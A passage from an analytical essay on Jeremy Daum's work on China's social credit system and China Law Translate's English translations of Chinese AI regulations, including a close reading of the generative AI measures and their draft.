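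Daum accepts much of this. In a 2018 interview he said that people had trouble finding out why they were on the defaulters' list and how to get off it, but he called this "more of a bureaucratic problem than anything else". In 2021 he wrote that some people had been blacklisted without the notice they were due, and that others had struggled to get removed even when they qualified. "Bureaucratic" seems too mild. By his own account, the central government still had not defined social credit in 2021, and the criteria for blacklisting had been vague from the start. Officials who work with loose definitions will treat similar people differently even if they follow every procedure correctly.

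His other, more serious concession is that if social credit only enforces the law, it is as good or bad as the laws it enforces, and China has speech laws that he says he cannot tolerate. Daum thinks the imaginary score draws attention away from such problems, and CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, likewise complains that it distracts people from the system's real dangers.

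### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The government has been trying to make the rules more uniform, and in November 2022 it published a draft national law on social credit. Daum told MIT Technology Review that the draft mostly repeated what cities like Shanghai already did and was no "major sea change" (the article was reposted by Pearls and Irritations as *China just announced a new social credit law. Here’s what it means*). The legislature had not passed the law as of 17 January 2026, when NPC Observer last updated *Social Credit System Development Law*.

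On 31 March 2025, China's State Council announced a guideline from Party and government leaders, with 23 measures meant to bring every type of organisation and person under unified rules. It still contained no universal score for people or companies, according to Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025). However, it was tougher on business. Firms that regulators class as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings. In *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, Interesse (2025) expected more blacklists in fields such as property, energy and internet services. In 2026 the State Council's General Office issued a plan for a comprehensive evaluation of companies' credit status, so the single grade for firms is becoming more important.

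The financial regulator's new blacklist shows how the procedures have improved. Its rules took effect on 1 October 2026 and cover conduct such as obtaining loans by fraud, according to Ni (2026) in *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成*. Officials must give notice before they list anyone and hear that person's objections, and people can apply for early removal after a year. Daum had found these protections missing in practice. But an economist quoted in the same report says the rules rely on penalties across many agencies, so that someone who breaks trust in one place faces restrictions everywhere. Daum had questioned the legality of these cross-agency penalties in 2018.

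Getting off a list does not erase the record either. *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary on the Party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, explains that "credit repair" changes a person's status from unrepaired to repaired but does not remove the history.

People in China also confuse the different kinds of credit. In Caixin's *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？* (2026), the columnist Liu Xinhai criticised a video by the prominent economist Li Daokui for mixing up government credit records, bank credit reports, court blacklists and ratings on shopping platforms. Liu warned that because of this confusion, people may apply to the wrong office or be cheated by agents who promise to clean up their credit.

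## How did Daum come to cover AI regulation, and what has the work added?

Daum became a commentator on technology through his work on social credit. He told The China Project in 2022 that the myth of the citizen score had become for him "a story about technology, more than a story about China or the U.S." In the same interview, Kaiser Kuo asked him about surveillance, big technology companies and opaque algorithms, all subjects well outside criminal procedure.

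Daum made that link himself, but the rest of his route into AI has to be inferred. Most of China's AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, often jointly with other agencies. CLT was already translating internet law, so it could add AI rules without changing its plans.

His work on children may also have helped. Daum has explained how the limits on online gaming grew out of China's laws on minors, and a similar worry appears in China's interim rules of July 2023 for generative AI services open to the public. The draft would have required providers to guard against any user becoming addicted, while the final version mentions only minors. Daum did not mention AI when discussing the gaming limits, so this connection is a guess.

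### Did fear of Chinese scoring shape AI rules abroad?

Daum told Kuo that the imaginary citizen score had influenced AI rules outside China. He had heard that when European officials were planning their rules, everyone was certain they wanted to ban two things, autonomous weapons and citizen scores like China's. He said a recent UN document on AI ethics included the same idea, and that people were amazed when China signed it. In his view, China saw no contradiction because it does not run such a score.

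UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. That ban has applied since February 2025. As Daum said, neither provision mentions China.

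Daum or his informant was wrong about the weapons, because the AI Act excludes purely military systems and so does not ban autonomous weapons. The texts also cannot show why their drafters wanted to ban scoring. Daum's account of the motive is second-hand but plausible, since the press had been describing a Chinese citizen score for years.

The European ban would mostly miss the real social credit system, because it covers AI, while the Chinese blacklists run on ordinary government records. Its test about unrelated settings comes closest to applying, since Chinese agencies do penalise people in one field for an offence in another. Daum said that Europeans had been looking at China's system wrongly, but that it had made them think about what they didn't want algorithms to do.

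### The translations

CLT has followed Chinese AI regulation since the first rules on recommendation algorithms. These are the main texts it has translated:

| Rules | In force | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | 1 March 2022 | Software that chooses what people see online |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | Technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, deepfakes included |
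| Generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services open to the mainland public |
| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| Measures on human-like AI services (CLT translated the draft) | 15 July 2026 | Chatbots that imitate a personality and keep up an emotional relationship |

The rules refer to one another constantly, so the translations are more useful as a set. For example, Article 4 of the labelling measures requires providers to put a visible label on anything covered by the first paragraph of Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions, but readers have to look up the list in those older provisions. It includes chatbots that imitate people, cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. CLT translated both documents, and AGORA reprints its versions as *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*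 (2025) and *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

The labelling measures also cover cases where a platform isn't sure whether content is AI-generated. If a file's metadata contains a hidden label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user posting the content declares it AI-generated, the platform must warn viewers that it might be. If the platform has only found traces of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated. Providers can supply a copy without a visible label to a user who asks for one, but they must explain the user's obligations and keep the logs for at least six months.

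CLT's terminology is less consistent than its coverage. Its translation of the 2023 rules is titled "Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services", but its translation of the labelling measures calls the same rules "Measures on the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". The draft on human-like AI became "Provisional Measures on the Administration", although its Chinese title ends in the same words as that of the 2023 rules, 管理暂行办法. Readers of Chinese will hardly notice, but someone searching in English could miss a rule or take "interim" and "provisional" for different legal categories. In 2015 Daum hoped that the site would produce standard English terms, and on this evidence it hasn't fully done so, even in its own titles.

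The newest rules cover human-like services. CLT published the draft in English in January 2026, within weeks of its release. The draft would have required a human operator to take over in some cases when a user seemed at risk of self-harm. Five agencies published the final version on 10 April, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) confirms that it took effect in July. University of Cologne's *Love, Simulated* calls it the world's first national regulation dedicated to such services. The regulation excludes customer service, study aids and work assistants unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

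### An example: Article 2 of the generative AI measures

The CAC released a draft of the generative AI measures on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. The official site posted the final text on 13 July, and CLT published an English version the same day, as the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures* shows. It also published a chart comparing the draft with the final text and an overview of the main changes.

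Article 2 of the draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* determines who has to follow the rules. In the English translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), the rules cover the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as services for the public. On that wording, a university laboratory would have to comply even if it never released its model. A contributor to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* thought holding researchers to such standards would be ambitious and unusual, but noted that the remaining articles were all about providers.

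A new paragraph in the final text settles the question. Companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies can develop and use generative AI outside these rules as long as they "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". CLT's English alone is enough to show that the laboratory is exempt, as is a bank that uses a model only for its own staff. A firm that sells only to customers abroad also appears to be exempt. The translators added the word "mainland" in brackets. The Chinese refers to the public within the country's territory, and the addition makes clear to foreign readers that this does not include Hong Kong or Macau.

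The exemption leaves some cases unclear. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, had earlier asked about a service that a provider licenses to one private company for internal use. They think the new paragraph only partly answers this, although an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account supported such arrangements. They also point out that the rules on deep synthesis and recommendation algorithms are not limited to services for the public. A company exempt from the generative AI measures may therefore still have to comply with these older rules.

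The Chinese text of the draft is ambiguous about whether it covered research. The sentence has one part about developing or using generative AI products and another about providing services to the public, with only a comma between them. Huang and colleagues joined the parts with "and to", which makes them two separate activities, so comparing the two English texts suggests that the government first tried to regulate research and then gave up. But the sentence could also mean developing or using such products in order to serve the public, in which case the draft never covered laboratory research. The later articles of the draft fit this second reading better. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) lists the narrower scope among four major changes, but part of that change may have been a clarification.

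Other changes are much clearer. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, while the final version calls for effective measures to improve it, which is more realistic for models that learn from the internet. The government also dropped a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a ban on profiling users from what they type, and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content. Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to feedback from legal experts and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime.

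The full translation also lets readers check experts' interpretations. Sun and Zeng write that Article 19 explicitly requires companies to hand over their actual training data and algorithms during an inspection. CLT's milder English requires companies to explain where their data comes from and how their algorithms work, and to provide "necessary" technical and data support. The article doesn't explicitly give inspectors a right to the data itself, though an inspector might well read it that way.

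### Who uses the AI translations

The clearest example is AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University. The observatory's *Know more about AI policy* describes it as an open dataset with the full text of every document. AGORA covers US federal law most deeply but also has a particular focus on China, and it uses CLT's English translations of the deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling rules. Researchers can therefore search Chinese rules alongside American ones without knowing about CLT, although each of those entries credits the site.

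AGORA warns that its copies may leave out footnotes and translators' notes. They also don't include the Chinese text for readers to check against. AGORA's entry for the generative AI measures lists a proposal date a year after the enactment date.

The summary on Longterm Wiki has a more serious error. It lists real-name verification of users as a requirement of the generative AI measures, but that was in the April draft and is not in the final text reproduced on the same page. Many services do have to verify their users' identities, but under the deep synthesis provisions. The summary also lists a security assessment before launch as a requirement for every provider, whereas Article 17 requires one only from services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Readers need a full translation, such as CLT's, to catch either mistake easily.

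Specialists also use CLT's translations. Huang and colleagues, working for DigiChina, a Stanford project that makes its own translations, consulted CLT's version of the draft generative AI measures during editing. Sun and Zeng quote the final measures in words that match CLT's.

The translations also brought Daum invitations to explain the rules. In The China Project's *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023), Kuo said when introducing him that he had published a translation of the new draft. Daum and Schaefer discussed how generative AI differs from deep synthesis and whether the draft would stifle innovation. The two had also discussed social credit in 2020.

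### What Daum thinks about regulating technology

Daum gave his general views in the February 2022 interview, which came before ChatGPT and so dealt with privacy and recommendation algorithms. He said China had been much more proactive than the United States in regulating new technology, especially when businesses use it. American lawmakers, he said, let companies push the limits and drew lines only afterwards. He said this had helped business, but the United States had been "going through it blind", and he thought people were beginning to see the need for comprehensive legislation.

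Daum was right about the order of events, but regulating first does not mean regulating well, and his comparison leaves out the harm done by unpredictable regulation. Companies can plan around a strict rule more easily than around a government that keeps changing course. A post on the University of Cologne blog describes how China's crackdown on its technology firms between 2020 and 2022 unnerved investors.

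His second claim was that the Chinese rules partly serve their stated purposes. He said that the Party will rein in anything that becomes a threat, but that the government also wants to protect people's privacy and limit the use of biometric data such as facial recognition. Later rules lend this claim some support. The deep synthesis provisions require a service that edits faces or voices to prompt its users to notify the person concerned and get that person's consent. The generative AI measures bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information.

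But this privacy is from companies, and the deep synthesis provisions leave users very little privacy from the state. They also make providers verify each user's real identity, keep logs and report illegal content to the authorities. Daum acknowledged in his 2019 article for Verfassungsblog that China lacks independent courts that might check the police, and that its government puts stability and social order ahead of individual rights.

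Daum said he used to struggle when colleagues asked what America could learn from China, and that technology regulation had made the question easier. He doesn't want other countries to copy Chinese law, and one of his examples is a warning about censorship. China censors freely and punishes people harshly for spreading rumours online, yet it still has a problem with fake news. This made him doubt that censorship would solve the problem in the United States. His point is fair, but it doesn't show how much worse China's problem would be without censorship, and much of what Chinese officials call a rumour may be true.

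He was also unhappy with the term "techno-authoritarianism", which Kuo raised in connection with Xinjiang. Daum thinks it confuses authoritarian governments' use of technology with the fear that technology itself is tyrannical because it controls what people see and conditions how they behave, a problem that could also arise in a democracy. He sees Xinjiang as a story of ethnic hatred, and thinks forced assimilation would continue there even without the technology. He suspected that reporters emphasise surveillance because it makes the story feel new and readers everywhere worry about being monitored.

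The distinction is useful, but Daum may draw it too sharply. In 2019 he warned that there would be less resistance in China to wrongful arrests from facial recognition errors and to profiling by opaque algorithms, and he wrote that stories from Xinjiang already confirmed such fears. Surveillance technology can make a policy like the one in Xinjiang easier to carry out on a large population, even though it didn't create that policy.

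Daum returned to these subjects in a March 2025 interview with The Wire China, where he compared the American and Chinese approaches to AI regulation and discussed data privacy in China and the future of TikTok. The interview is his latest known one on AI and predates the rules on human-like services.

Other specialists put less weight on the stated aims of Chinese rules. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that two competing goals, control and growth, have shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017, and that the balance shifts with how China sees its own technological and economic position. Daum never claimed that privacy was the only aim, so the two views are partly compatible, but Singer and Sheehan's better explains why the rules change. The generative AI measures lost their ban on profiling users between the April 2023 draft and the final text in July,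 although users' need for privacy had presumably not fallen. The final text also added articles encouraging innovation, and the CAC now shared responsibility with agencies whose job is to promote industry and science.
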